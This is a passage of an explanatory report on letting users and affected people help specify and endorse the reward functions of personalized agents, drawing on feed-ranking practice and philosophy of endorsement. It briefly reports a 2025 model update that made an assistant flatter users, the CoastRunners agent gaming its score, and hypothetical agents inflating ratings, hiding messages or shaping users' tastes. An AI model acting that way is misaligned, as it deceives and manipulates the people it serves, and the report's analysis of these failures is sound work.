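# Can users help specify the reward function of a personalized agent? Reflective endorsement of objectives as a route to value alignment

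## Reward functions and the agents that learn from them

A personalized agent is a learning system that adapts its behaviour to one user. Examples include a social network feed that orders posts, a tutoring program that picks a pupil's next exercise, and an assistant that remembers how its user likes emails drafted. Any such system needs an objective, a measure of which behaviour is better, and the company or body that runs the system (the operator) usually writes it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves its behaviour by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. This report is about whether users, and other people the agent affects, could help write that rule.

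One example will run through all the sections: an agent that picks a person's reading and video each evening.

### States, actions and return

At each step the evening agent has some information about its situation, called the state in reinforcement learning: the time, what the person has opened tonight, and how long they stayed with it. The agent then takes an action, here showing the person one article or clip. It receives a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. A recorded or imagined sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, define a policy as a mapping from states to the probability of each action. Training changes the policy but not the reward function, which Sutton and Barto place outside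 the agent because it defines the task.

The sum of the rewards over a whole stretch is the return. Later rewards often count for less, and the usual formula is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. A γ of 1 counts every reward in full, which works when the stretch has an end, as an evening does.

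The agent learns to maximize the total, which can mean passing up an immediate reward. Suppose the reward is minutes watched and γ is 0.9. A short film would keep the person watching for 5 minutes, and then they would go to bed. The first part of a serial would keep them watching for only 2 minutes but lead to two more parts of 4 minutes each. The film has a return of 5 and the serial has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.84, so a well-trained agent picks the serial. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* notes more generally that a state can yield little immediate reward and still be worth reaching for the rewards that follow it.

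Since the return reduces a trajectory to one number, a reward function and its discount factor together rank trajectories from best to worst. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* presents a method for checking reward functions that relies on this ranking. The ranking helps users specify rewards because most people have no opinion about whether a clip deserves 0.3 or 0.4, but can readily say which of two evenings they would rather have had.

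Commercial feeds use this framework. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write the ideal objective for Pinterest as a discounted sum of rewards. The policy picks the next post, and the reward is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set time, and 0 otherwise. Return visits are rare and come late, so the Pinterest team trains on earlier signals instead. Saves and downloads count in a post's favour, and views of under a second count against it. The team looked for behaviours that tended to precede more frequent use, with session length as one intermediate step. At all nine cut-offs they tried, from 2 to 38 minutes, people came back sooner after sessions above the cut-off than after sessions below it, by a median of about 2.2 hours at the 5-minute cut-off. The team acknowledges that this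 is a correlation, and the analysis does not measure whether people were glad of the longer sessions.

### How a feed gets its objective

At the moment of ordering posts, most large feeds use something simpler than a full reinforcement learner. Models predict how the user will respond to each candidate, and a formula adds the predictions up:

score(u, i) = Σ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

In this formula, u is the user, i is the item, fₖ is one predicted signal (such as the probability that this user will like this post) and wₖ is the weight on that signal. The feed shows the items with the highest scores, usually after further filtering.

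X (2026) lists fifteen such predictions in the notes to its published feed code. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The release does not appear to include the values of these weights, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a January 2026 comment from a German media research institute. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports weights from an earlier release in 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. A like counted for half a retweet, and a reply counted for 27 retweets. Different weights would produce a very different feed from the same predictions. With the 2023 weights, and ignoring every other signal, a post with a 2% chance of drawing a reply scores 0.54, higher than the 0.25 for a post with a 50% chance of a like.

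Companies mostly choose the weights by testing. For Instagram's main feed, Meta uses an automated search on live traffic to tune the weights against a few company-wide metrics, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Baseline and Incremental*. Meta can add a new term to the formula within hours by changing a configuration, and it judges each addition in a randomised experiment on real users. LinkedIn's feed has the same general design. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, report that their new prediction model is better than the old one, based on increases of 2.10% in time spent and 3.52% in likes, comments and reshares.

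The "objective" of a feed can mean several things. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes four levels. The highest is company goals, such as daily active users and revenue. The second is team goals, which a company checks over 6 to 12 months by comparing users who got new features with a group who did not. The third is the one- or two-week tests that determine whether a change launches, and the lowest is the weights in the ranking formula. A user who could set the weights would still be using a system that the operator steers by the other three levels.

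Some newer systems tailor the weights to each person. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, trains a policy that picks a set of weights for each user and search query. Kuaishou's engineers wrote the reward. Its satisfaction component falls to zero if the user rephrases the query, and otherwise rises when the user searches again soon and comes back the next day. The weights are personalized, but users have no say in them, so they may not be the ones users would choose.

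### What people do and what they say

Nearly all of this relies on revealed preference, which is what a person seems to want judging by behaviour such as clicks, rather than stated preference, which is what the person says they want. Operators know that the two can differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with material that comes close to breaking the site's rules, even when they later tell the company that they dislike it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already asking users about individual posts and predicting the answers for everyone else, though one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers.

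A feed ranked for engagement can differ widely from one ranked by the values its users choose. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose the values they wanted their feed to express, a language model labelled posts for those values, and the system re-ranked the feed to match. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order. The engagement ranking was therefore no guide to what these participants had asked for, though this does not prove that the new feeds were better for anyone.

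Neither stated preferences nor behaviour deserves full trust as evidence. Someone may sincerely ask for documentaries and never open one. Behaviour is also distorted, in large part by habit. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's prediction of whether a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) proposes keeping behavioural data but weighting each behaviour by how faithfully it signals value to the user, while allowing for noise in the predictions. Measuring that faithfulness first requires someone to decide what "value to the user" means.

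### How a language assistant gets its objective

Assistants such as ChatGPT get their objective differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process plainly. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and then on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much weight each one gets.

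Knox cautions that the "reward function" in training on human preferences is not a reward function in the usual sense. It typically scores one response to one prompt, so the scores are not summed over the weeks a person may spend with an assistant.

Most personalization happens after training. The user gives instructions, and a memory feature stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's context in later ones. The trained model is the same for every user.

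### Three different powers

Someone who wants an agent to behave differently might change an instruction, a ranking weight or a training reward. These are different kinds of control, although people often call them all "controlling the algorithm". The rest of this report distinguishes between them.

An instruction gives the agent more information to act on but leaves its policy and reward function as the operator set them. The operator also decides which instructions users can give. For example, in June 2026 Instagram extended Your Algorithm, which lets users pick topics that interest them, to its main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Users cannot use it to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). In December, Instagram gave US teenagers a blunter choice, to opt out of the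 algorithm, as the first part of a legal settlement by Meta (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*).

Changing a ranking weight changes the formula a feed uses to sort posts, and takes effect the next time the feed sorts them. *Bonsai* (2025) presents a feed that lets users set these weights. The system ranks posts separately on dimensions such as relevance, recency and popularity, gives each post points for its place in each ranking, multiplies the points by the user's weights, and adds them up. Bonsai also takes instructions, since a language model judges relevance from the user's own description of what they want. Rewriting that description can change the relevance ranking without changing the weights.

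Changing the training reward alters an agent most deeply. The change takes effect only through further training, it reaches everyone who shares the model, and its consequences are hard to foresee. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that included, among other changes, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the main reward signal, and the model began to flatter people and to endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which quickly eased much of the problem, but removing the effects of the new training required going back to the previous model, which took about a day.

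The users who gave those thumbs ratings supplied data for a training reward, but none of them decided whether the ratings should count or how much. When an operator says that its users shape the model, it often means only that they supply this kind of data.

### An evening with two endings

Suppose the evening agent could produce either of two sessions. In Session L, the person watches for 90 minutes, runs 45 minutes past their bedtime, and later rates the evening 4 out of 10. In Session S, they watch for 30 minutes, stop by bedtime, and later rate the evening 8.

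| | Session L | Session S |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 90 | 30 |
| Later self-rating (out of 10) | 4 | 8 |
| Minutes past bedtime | 45 | 0 |
| Return if only minutes count | 90 | 30 |
| Return with weights 0.02, 1 and −0.1 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

If the reward counts only minutes watched, L earns three times as much as S. If the reward function instead gives 0.02 for each minute watched, 1 for each rating point and −0.1 for each minute past bedtime, the undiscounted totals are 1.8 + 4 − 4.5 = 1.3 for L and 0.6 + 8 − 0 = 8.6 for S, so S ranks higher.

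The weights act as exchange rates between the terms. Here, one point of self-rating is worth 50 minutes of watching, or offsets 10 minutes of lost sleep. If the weight on watching rises from 0.02 to 0.15 while the other weights and the two evenings stay the same, L wins again, by 13.0 to 12.5.

It is unclear who should choose the weights. The operator has the data and can run the tests, but its measures may well favour L if long sessions go with quick return visits, as they do at Pinterest. The user is the obvious authority on what an hour of their own sleep is worth, but they may never have thought about it and might answer differently at eleven at night than at seven in the morning. Many would not answer at all. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people tend to use the ranking controls that platforms already offer. The table also leaves out the effect on a partner trying to sleep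 beside the lit screen.

A user who types in rewards of 0.02, 1 and −0.1 might still misstate what they want, even if they know exactly what that is. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat a reward function that a person writes as evidence of what the person wants, to be considered alongside their corrections, comparisons and other behaviour.

The question is whether users and other people an agent affects can shape its reward function, and whether their reflective endorsement of it (approval that they keep after understanding the objective and seeing its consequences) would align the agent with their values. The next section sets the standard for such an endorsement. Later sections cover the steps in order: choosing who takes part, drawing out what they want, turning that into a reward function without reward misdesign (where the best policy under the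 function is not the behaviour its author wanted), letting people inspect the result, using it alongside behavioural data, re-checking it as the agent and user change, and settling conflicts.

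## What an endorsement must satisfy to count as alignment

Aligning an agent with a person could mean making it do what they say or what is good for them, which often differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, each of which could produce a different feed for the same person.

### Six things an agent could align with

Suppose the user asks the evening agent for documentaries at nine o'clock. They have in mind something absorbing that ends by half past ten, because they start work early. On most nights, though, they give up on the documentary after ten minutes and watch comedy clips until quarter past eleven, while their partner tries to sleep beside them.

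| Target | The agent does what… | On this evening, it might… |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | show a four-hour documentary |
| Expressed intentions | the user means | show a documentary that ends by 10:30 |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | show comedy clips until 11:15 |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | show comedy clips, but stop at 10:30 |
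| Interests | is objectively best for the user | suggest an early night and no screen |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the user or society sees it | stop when the partner goes to bed |

An agent that follows instructions can take them too literally, as in the four-hour documentary example. Following intentions avoids this, but Gabriel points out that a person can clearly intend something misinformed or harmful. Informed preferences exclude mistakes of fact and reasoning, but a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt themselves or someone else. Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about the core of well-being, such as health and social relationships, so interests set a sensible limit on what AI may do. Interests are still not a complete guide, because theft can be in the thief's interest.

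Gabriel favours values as the target for alignment, partly because a set of principles can combine the other targets. For example, under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, a user could direct the agent as they like so long as they harm nobody else. This leaves open which values to use and who chooses them. Gabriel sees the task as finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse on reflection, rather than finding the true moral theory and building it into machines.

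Gabriel has whole societies in mind, but the same test can apply to one person's reward function, whichever of the six targets its author intended. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a reward function could encode any of the six, although it may not be the best way to encode norms.

### Why satisfying preferences is not enough

Researchers rely on revealed preferences as heavily as operators do. The standard measures of a recommender treat behaviour as the ground truth about satisfaction, as *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) examine the justification for this practice in *Like It or Not*. The usual account is that a recommender estimates what users prefer and uses the estimate to find items that are good for them. This is a moral claim as well as a technical one,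 because it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer.

Khosrowi and Beck argue that the justification is defective because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Most of its research therefore lacks a clear theory of which preferences matter for welfare and relies on old economic theories that conflict with decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy. A feed might still do its users good, but its success at predicting clicks would not show that it does.

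Another problem is mathematical. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a point Gabriel takes from the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Suppose the user in the previous section chose Session L, the 90-minute evening. A reward for minutes alone explains the choice. So does the mixed reward with 0.15 per minute, under which L narrowly wins because the user cares about sleep, but not quite enough to stop. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every evening equally good.

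If people sometimes fail to act on what they care about, even the weights that favour S are possible. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about how rational the user is, and the viewing log alone is not enough to check that assumption.

### What it is to endorse a desire

Philosophers studied the gap between what people do and what they endorse long before feeds existed, often while asking what makes an action free. Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 essay, reprinted in the collection *Free Will* (Watson, 1982), distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. The most important kind of second-order desire is the second-order volition, a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Wishing to have the desire is not enough, since a doctor who treats addicts might want to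 feel a craving for a drug, in order to understand it, without wanting to act on the craving.

Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and loses. The wanton addict follows whichever desire is strongest and has no view about which should win. The willing addict is delighted with the craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

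Three people might each watch comedy until 11:15 every night. One resents the habit, another has never thought about it, and the third considers it the best part of the day. If their viewing logs were identical, an agent that learned only from the logs would treat them the same way. To tell them apart, a designer would have to ask them how they feel about the habit.

The philosopher Scanlon, discussing this kind of theory, separates whether someone is responsible for a desire from whether it is fully their own, in the sense of being part of who they are. An operator might point out that all three viewers chose to keep watching. That choice may well make the resentful viewer responsible for their late nights, but it does not make the desire to keep watching part of who they are.

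A second-order volition is not necessarily a considered judgement, since Frankfurt allows that a person can form one capriciously. Gary Watson's 1975 essay *Free Agency* instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit the opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. People can also value something but want it more strongly than they value it, as is probably usual with the last video clip they watch at night. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life.

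Watson's essay gives reasons to be cautious when asking users about their values. A desire can affect a person's judgement while it lasts. At eleven at night, a user may sincerely think another episode is worthwhile, but not think so before or after. Moral language can also mislead. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still feel averse to it when they no longer see any reason against it. Similarly, a user who says they ought to watch documentaries may only be repeating what their parents said.

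Appetites can be part of what people value. People value a good dinner partly because they get hungry, and a user can wholeheartedly value silly videos, so a test of endorsement should not favour self-improvement.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) describes reflection as stepping back from an impulse and asking whether it is really a reason to act. For Korsgaard, an impulse that survives this scrutiny is a reason. The lectures address why morality has authority over us, a much larger question than what to watch, but one of their examples is relevant to reward functions.

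Korsgaard considers a lawyer who discovers that a dead client made a later will, leaving a fortune to a worthless nephew instead of medical research. The lawyer disapproves of suppressing wills because injustice generally does damage, but can see that suppressing this one would do only good. The general disapproval no longer seems like a reason to honor the will. Korsgaard concludes that people have to test their particular motives as well as their general dispositions.

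A reward function is also a general rule, and a user can approve of the rule without approving of everything the agent does under it. For example, a user may approve of a penalty for every minute past bedtime but still object when the agent cuts off a final that is held only once every four years, in another time zone.

Korsgaard thinks that in this scrutiny people draw on their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a member of a religion. For example, a parent who has promised to take a child swimming at seven o'clock has a reason to stop watching that the same person would not have on holiday.

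None of this yet rules out manipulation. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* describes a society that conditions its members from birth. In the introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether its citizens might have exactly the desires they want to have. Watson admits that this possibility is a problem for *Free Agency* as well as for Frankfurt.

John Christman responds by looking at how a desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) quotes the conditions he proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. Suppose the user learns that their taste for true crime grew over six months as the feed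 showed them more and more of it. The taste passes this test if they are happy about how it developed, but not if they feel used.

Christman later described the requirement as a lack of alienation. According to a review of his later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person is autonomous if sustained self-reflection would not alienate them from their way of life, even if they could not give up their deepest commitments. *Autonomous by Default* (Quante, 2013) criticizes Christman for replacing identification with non-alienation. For a feed, using both standards seems reasonable. Nobody will identify with the weight on video length, so it is enough that they would not object to it. But if the agent trades away the user's sleep, the user should actively approve of the trade.

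### The argument for endorsed objectives

These ideas support the following argument:

1. People have authority over their own good. Where an agent affects only its user, the user's considered judgement should count for more than anyone else's.
2. Behaviour often misreports that judgement, because of habit, craving, ignorance and the limited choices on offer.
3. People correct some of these errors when they reflect with good information.
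4. Therefore, an objective that the user has endorsed on reflection has a better claim to guide the agent than one that somebody has only inferred from the user's behaviour.

One ground for the first premise is that people usually know more than anyone else about their own lives. The other is that the decision is theirs to make, even if they get it wrong. The second premise has the most support. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient for value alignment.

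The third premise is the most doubtful. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that defining autonomy through self-reflection seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve, and that reflecting can itself be disruptive. The argument needs reflection to improve people's understanding of their own good only a little. But if reflection made them more confused about it, the conclusion would rest only on their right to decide for themselves.

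The argument counts only against objectives that nobody has checked with the user. It does not imply that operators should ignore behaviour. An operator could infer a reward function from clicks, explain it to the user and ask for approval. If the user understood and approved of it, they would have endorsed the objective.

The first premise concerns who should decide and who is well placed to judge. It doesn't define a good life as getting what one endorses, so Khosrowi and Beck's criticism doesn't apply here, even though an endorsement looks like one more preference for the agent to satisfy. Users can have that authority and still be wrong about what will make them better off.

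### Objections and replies

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that his account leads to a regress. If a desire becomes truly mine when I have a second-order volition in favour of it, it is unclear why that volition does not need a third-order one behind it, and so on. Frankfurt answers that when a person commits themselves decisively, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and no further question remains. Watson thinks this is arbitrary, because a second-order desire is just another desire and has no special authority. Korsgaard stops the regress with practical identity, but Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to grant or withhold endorsement at all, and how it works out what counts as a reason.

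Designers of feeds can make progress without resolving this regress. Watson observes that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires to approve of. It would therefore be pointless to ask users whether they approve of their own approval. It would be more useful to show them two complete evenings, ask which is better, and check whether the answer fits with the other things they care about. For practical purposes, the regress stops when more information and thought no longer change the answer.

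A person can also endorse an objective that gives them too little. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune may accept deprivation more easily than someone who grew up in better circumstances. For example, a full-time carer might ask the agent for nothing longer than ten minutes, because for years somebody has called them away after about that long. They would understand the setting and approve of it whenever the agent asked. Further reflection might not help, since they would reflect with the same low expectations.

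Christman's test would detect this if the carer would have resisted the change in their expectations, but many people accept such changes as natural. An operator can at least offer an occasional longer film and make the limit easy to lift. Even so, Sen's point shows that endorsement cannot guarantee a good objective, so a person's basic interests need some protection that does not depend on what they have learned to expect.

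Even if real reflection is this unreliable, aiming for what the user would want after perfect reflection is a problem because the actual user may reject it. Suppose the operator predicts that, with full information and unlimited patience, the user would want an hour of Portuguese lessons every evening, but the user says no. If the agent plays the lessons anyway, it overrides a real person in favour of an imaginary one whom the operator has defined. Gabriel makes the related point that using informed preferences as a target requires somebody to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they can actually observe.

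Some philosophers would go further and say that reason rules out certain ends altogether, such as, in Gabriel's example, devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. But there is little agreement about which ends reason requires. The prediction about Portuguese is better used as advice, which the user can ignore. The agent will then sometimes follow a choice that its user would have rejected after thinking harder, which seems acceptable as long as the user can change their mind.

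Many people will also endorse aims that hurt others. Frankfurt states that second-order volitions need not express any moral view, and a user might decide after long reflection that they want a feed to help them humiliate a colleague. The first premise of the argument covers only the user's own good, so it gives the user no authority over the colleague. Gabriel also warns about preferences concerning other people's private behaviour. An agent that simply counted these preferences could restrict those people's freedom. An endorsement therefore needs a limit that does not come from the user, and legitimate aims can still conflict within it.

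Charles Taylor's 1976 essay *Responsibility for Self*, also in Watson's collection, raises a problem for reward functions in particular. Someone who overeats can weigh the pleasure of cake against high cholesterol and trouble with stairs, or they can see the habit as degrading and want to be someone who isn't ruled by appetite. Taylor argues that the second way of thinking relies on contrasts, such as noble and base, that are lost when people treat everything as an amount of satisfaction.

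A reward function puts everything on one scale. If the user wants to stop being someone who scrolls in bed, there may be no way of weighing minutes of scrolling against sleep that expresses this. They could still approve of a reward function because it leads to the evenings they want, without thinking it describes what they care about.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the whole approach, arguing that an AI system should meet the norms that suit its role rather than target preferences. Current training already works somewhat like this. People who compare an assistant's answers for a company typically apply standards such as harmlessness rather than report what they would like as users, and the system learns an approximation of those standards from their judgements. The right target for a general assistant would then be the ideal of a good assistant. For a feed, it might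 be something like the ideal of a good librarian, who would not choose books for a reader by how hard they are to put down.

This objection is right about much of what an agent does. Users should not have to specify that their feed must not deceive them. But role norms leave a lot open, and even an excellent librarian has to ask what the reader is looking for. Somebody also has to decide the norms of a new role, and if the operator decides alone, users again have no say. Users and other affected people could endorse norms the same way they endorse weights, which is close to what Gabriel proposes for society as a whole. Role norms therefore reduce how much each user has to settle, but endorsement is still needed.

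Norms also affect what the reward function must take into account. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from offering another episode once the user has said goodnight. Whether an offer breaks this rule depends on what the user said earlier, so either the reward function has to take history into account or the state has to record that the user said goodnight.

### Endorsing the objective, the behaviour and the outcome

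Users can approve of a reward function before the agent learns from it, of the agent's behaviour once it has learned, or of the results in hindsight. A user who approves of one of these may not approve of the others.

Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A player might well have approved of the score as an objective, but would have rejected the behaviour after seeing it. The evening agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose the user approves of the weights 0.02, 1 and −0.1, and the agent learns to show a heartwarming clip just before it asks for a rating. If the clip raises the rating by two points, the agent gains as much reward as it would from 100 more minutes of watching, although the rest of the evening is no better. The user could easily miss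 this reward misdesign when reading the weights.

Good behaviour can also have a bad outcome. The user may agree that a highly praised film was a sensible choice and still regret watching it because it reminded them of a death in the family. The regret is due to bad luck, not a fault in the objective. Bad behaviour can also have a good outcome, as when the agent hides an urgent message from work and the user has a lovely evening that they would never have agreed to on those terms.

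Users have the least information when they approve an objective in advance, but the agent has not yet had a chance to influence them. They know the most in hindsight, but by then the agent may have changed the standards by which they judge. A user who has grown fond of true crime after six months of it will probably look back with approval. If the operator used only hindsight ratings as a reward, the agent could score well by making its users easier to please.

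It is therefore safer to look for approval at all of these points. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, similarly requires that people continue to endorse principles for AI after seeing them in practice. For a personal agent, the later approval should also make sense by the standards the user held at the start, or the user should be able to explain why they changed those standards.

### Conditions for an endorsement

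An endorsement counts towards alignment to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. The user understands the objective. They should be able to predict roughly which of two evenings it would rank higher. Operators cannot take this for granted. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a finding by Dokoupil and Peska that users' ideas of what recommenders aim for differ substantially from what the systems optimize.
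2. The user knows the likely consequences, including what they would give up and what the agent might do to score well.
3. The agent did not produce the endorsement. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms influence who their users are, and CITRIS, a University of California research centre, reports on a study of recommenders that shape preferences in potentially harmful ways. Nobody's tastes are free from influence, so a realistic requirement is that the user would not reject the influence if they knew about it and could think about it freely.
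4. The endorsement is stable. The user gives it in the morning as well as late at night, and keeps it after living with the results.
5. The user can revoke it at any time and without penalty, and the agent's behaviour then changes.
6. The objective stays within the rights of other people, including those who never use the agent.

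## Deciding who takes part and what they may decide

The user of the evening agent cannot confirm on their own that its objective respects other people's rights. The user's partner never signed up for the agent and has no settings to change, but loses sleep because of what it shows. The operator therefore has to decide whom to ask about the objective, and how much of it their answers can change. Value-sensitive design is a procedure for finding out which people and values a technology affects. Participatory design also gives some of those people a share in the decisions.

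### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing value-sensitive design at the University of Washington in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They use "value" broadly. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), a study of algorithms that assign pupils to schools, gives the usual definition of a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, with special weight on values that matter ethically.

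A design team carries out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and goes back to each one when the others turn up something new.

In the conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology affects, which of their values are at stake, and what those values mean. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) gives a typical question for this stage: which values, and whose, should the design support? A team working on the evening agent would soon notice that "rest" can mean sleep or an hour of doing nothing useful, and that an agent can provide one while reducing the other.

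In the empirical investigation, the team studies how people think and behave. Friedman and David Hendry's 2019 book, *Value Sensitive Design*, describes seventeen methods for the whole process. In one, an interviewer asks whether something about a technology is all right, and then why. In another, the team writes a story in which the technology is widely used, paying attention to people who don't use it. A story about the evening agent might follow a teacher whose pupils were all up until one in the morning.

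The technical investigation examines how existing designs help or hinder a value, or produces a new design that supports it. Autoplay is an obvious design to examine because it makes continuing the effortless choice.

Throughout, the team distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. The evening agent's direct stakeholders are its user and perhaps a child who borrows the account. Its indirect stakeholders include the user's partner, the people who make the films, and colleagues who are affected when the user has slept for only five hours.

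It is hard to limit who counts as a stakeholder, since every human on the planet could in theory be an indirect one, according to *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026). Later versions of the method narrow the group to people the technology significantly affects, but the researcher still decides who gets priority. The paper warns that unchecked intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to already marginalized communities.

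One way to check these intuitions for a reward function is to imagine an agent that maximizes it perfectly and ask who would be worse off. With weights of 0.02 on minutes watched, 1 on self-rating and −0.1 on minutes past bedtime, the partner's sleep counts only when the partner and the user happen to have the same bedtime.

The team also traces value tensions, which can arise between people or within one person. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), a study of these tensions in industrial recommender systems, notes that stakeholders can hold conflicting views even about similar values. Friedman and Hendry's book describes a method for handling such tensions, called value dams and flows. The team first discards any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose (the dams), then favours the remaining options that many people find appealing (the flows).

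Suppose the team asks 70 users and 30 partners what the agent should do at eleven o'clock, and lets people favour more than one option:

| Option | Strongly opposed: users | Strongly opposed: partners | In favour: users | In favour: partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the screen off | 11 | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| Stop autoplay | 2 | 1 | 40 | 25 |
| Leave autoplay on | 2 | 20 | 45 | 2 |

If strong opposition from 10% of people rules out an option, the agent can't switch the screen off (12% opposed) or leave autoplay on (22% opposed), so it stops autoplay. But if the team had asked only the users, leaving autoplay on would have survived, with under 3% opposed, and would have been the most popular option. The result also depends on the cut-off, since no option survives at 2%.

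### From "rest" to a number

An engineer can't build a value like "rest" directly. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy first translates a value into norms, which spell out what respecting the value involves, and then translates the norms into design requirements specific enough to test. In his example of housing for laying hens, the value of animal welfare leads to a norm about living space and then to a minimum area for each hen.

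An agent that learns from rewards needs one more level, a quantity that the reward function can weigh:

| Level | For the evening agent | Some of what people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Rest | Whose rest matters, and whether unwinding counts |
| Norm | Do not keep me up | What the agent is responsible for |
| Design requirement | No autoplay after 23:00 | Which behaviour to forbid, and when |
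| Reward feature | Minutes past bedtime | How to measure lateness, and what weight to give it |

None of these steps follows by logic alone. Someone who values rest might instead choose the norm "show me nothing that makes me anxious", which would rule out the news at ten o'clock but allow comedy until midnight. Only the user can say which norm is closer to what they meant.

The norm "do not keep me up" also covers much more than the requirement. An agent could obey the ban on autoplay and still show the first half of a two-part thriller at 22:50. The time in the requirement is a guess based on an ordinary schedule, and it would be wrong for a nurse who gets home from a shift at eleven. Turning the norm into a requirement takes both the user's knowledge of their own evenings and an engineer's knowledge of what else the agent could do.

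Turning the requirement into a reward feature replaces a prohibition with a penalty, which the agent will accept whenever it gains more reward elsewhere. The feature also counts every late minute equally, even when the agent had nothing to do with the lateness, such as when the user is up with a sick child and puts on a film.

Small choices about measurement can reverse the result. In the earlier example, Session L lasted 90 minutes, ran 45 minutes past bedtime and earned a self-rating of 4, while Session S lasted 30 minutes, ended on time and earned an 8. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each minute watched, 1 for each rating point and −0.1 for each late minute, and the user's bedtime is 22:30. Session S then scores 11.0 and Session L scores 8.5. If an engineer copies the 23:00 from the autoplay rule into the definition of bedtime, Session L is only 15 minutes late and its score rises to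 11.5, which beats Session S even though the weights and the user's views about rest haven't changed. An operator that consults users about values but leaves the measurements to its engineers could easily miss this.

A reviewer can also read the hierarchy upwards, by asking what each requirement or feature is for. Counting minutes past bedtime helps the agent avoid keeping the user up, which in turn protects the user's rest. If an operator proposes rewarding "sessions per week" and nobody can name a value of the user's that it serves, it probably serves the operator. Van de Poel aims to bring such judgements into the open so that people can debate them, but the hierarchy doesn't settle whose view should prevail.

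### What participatory design adds

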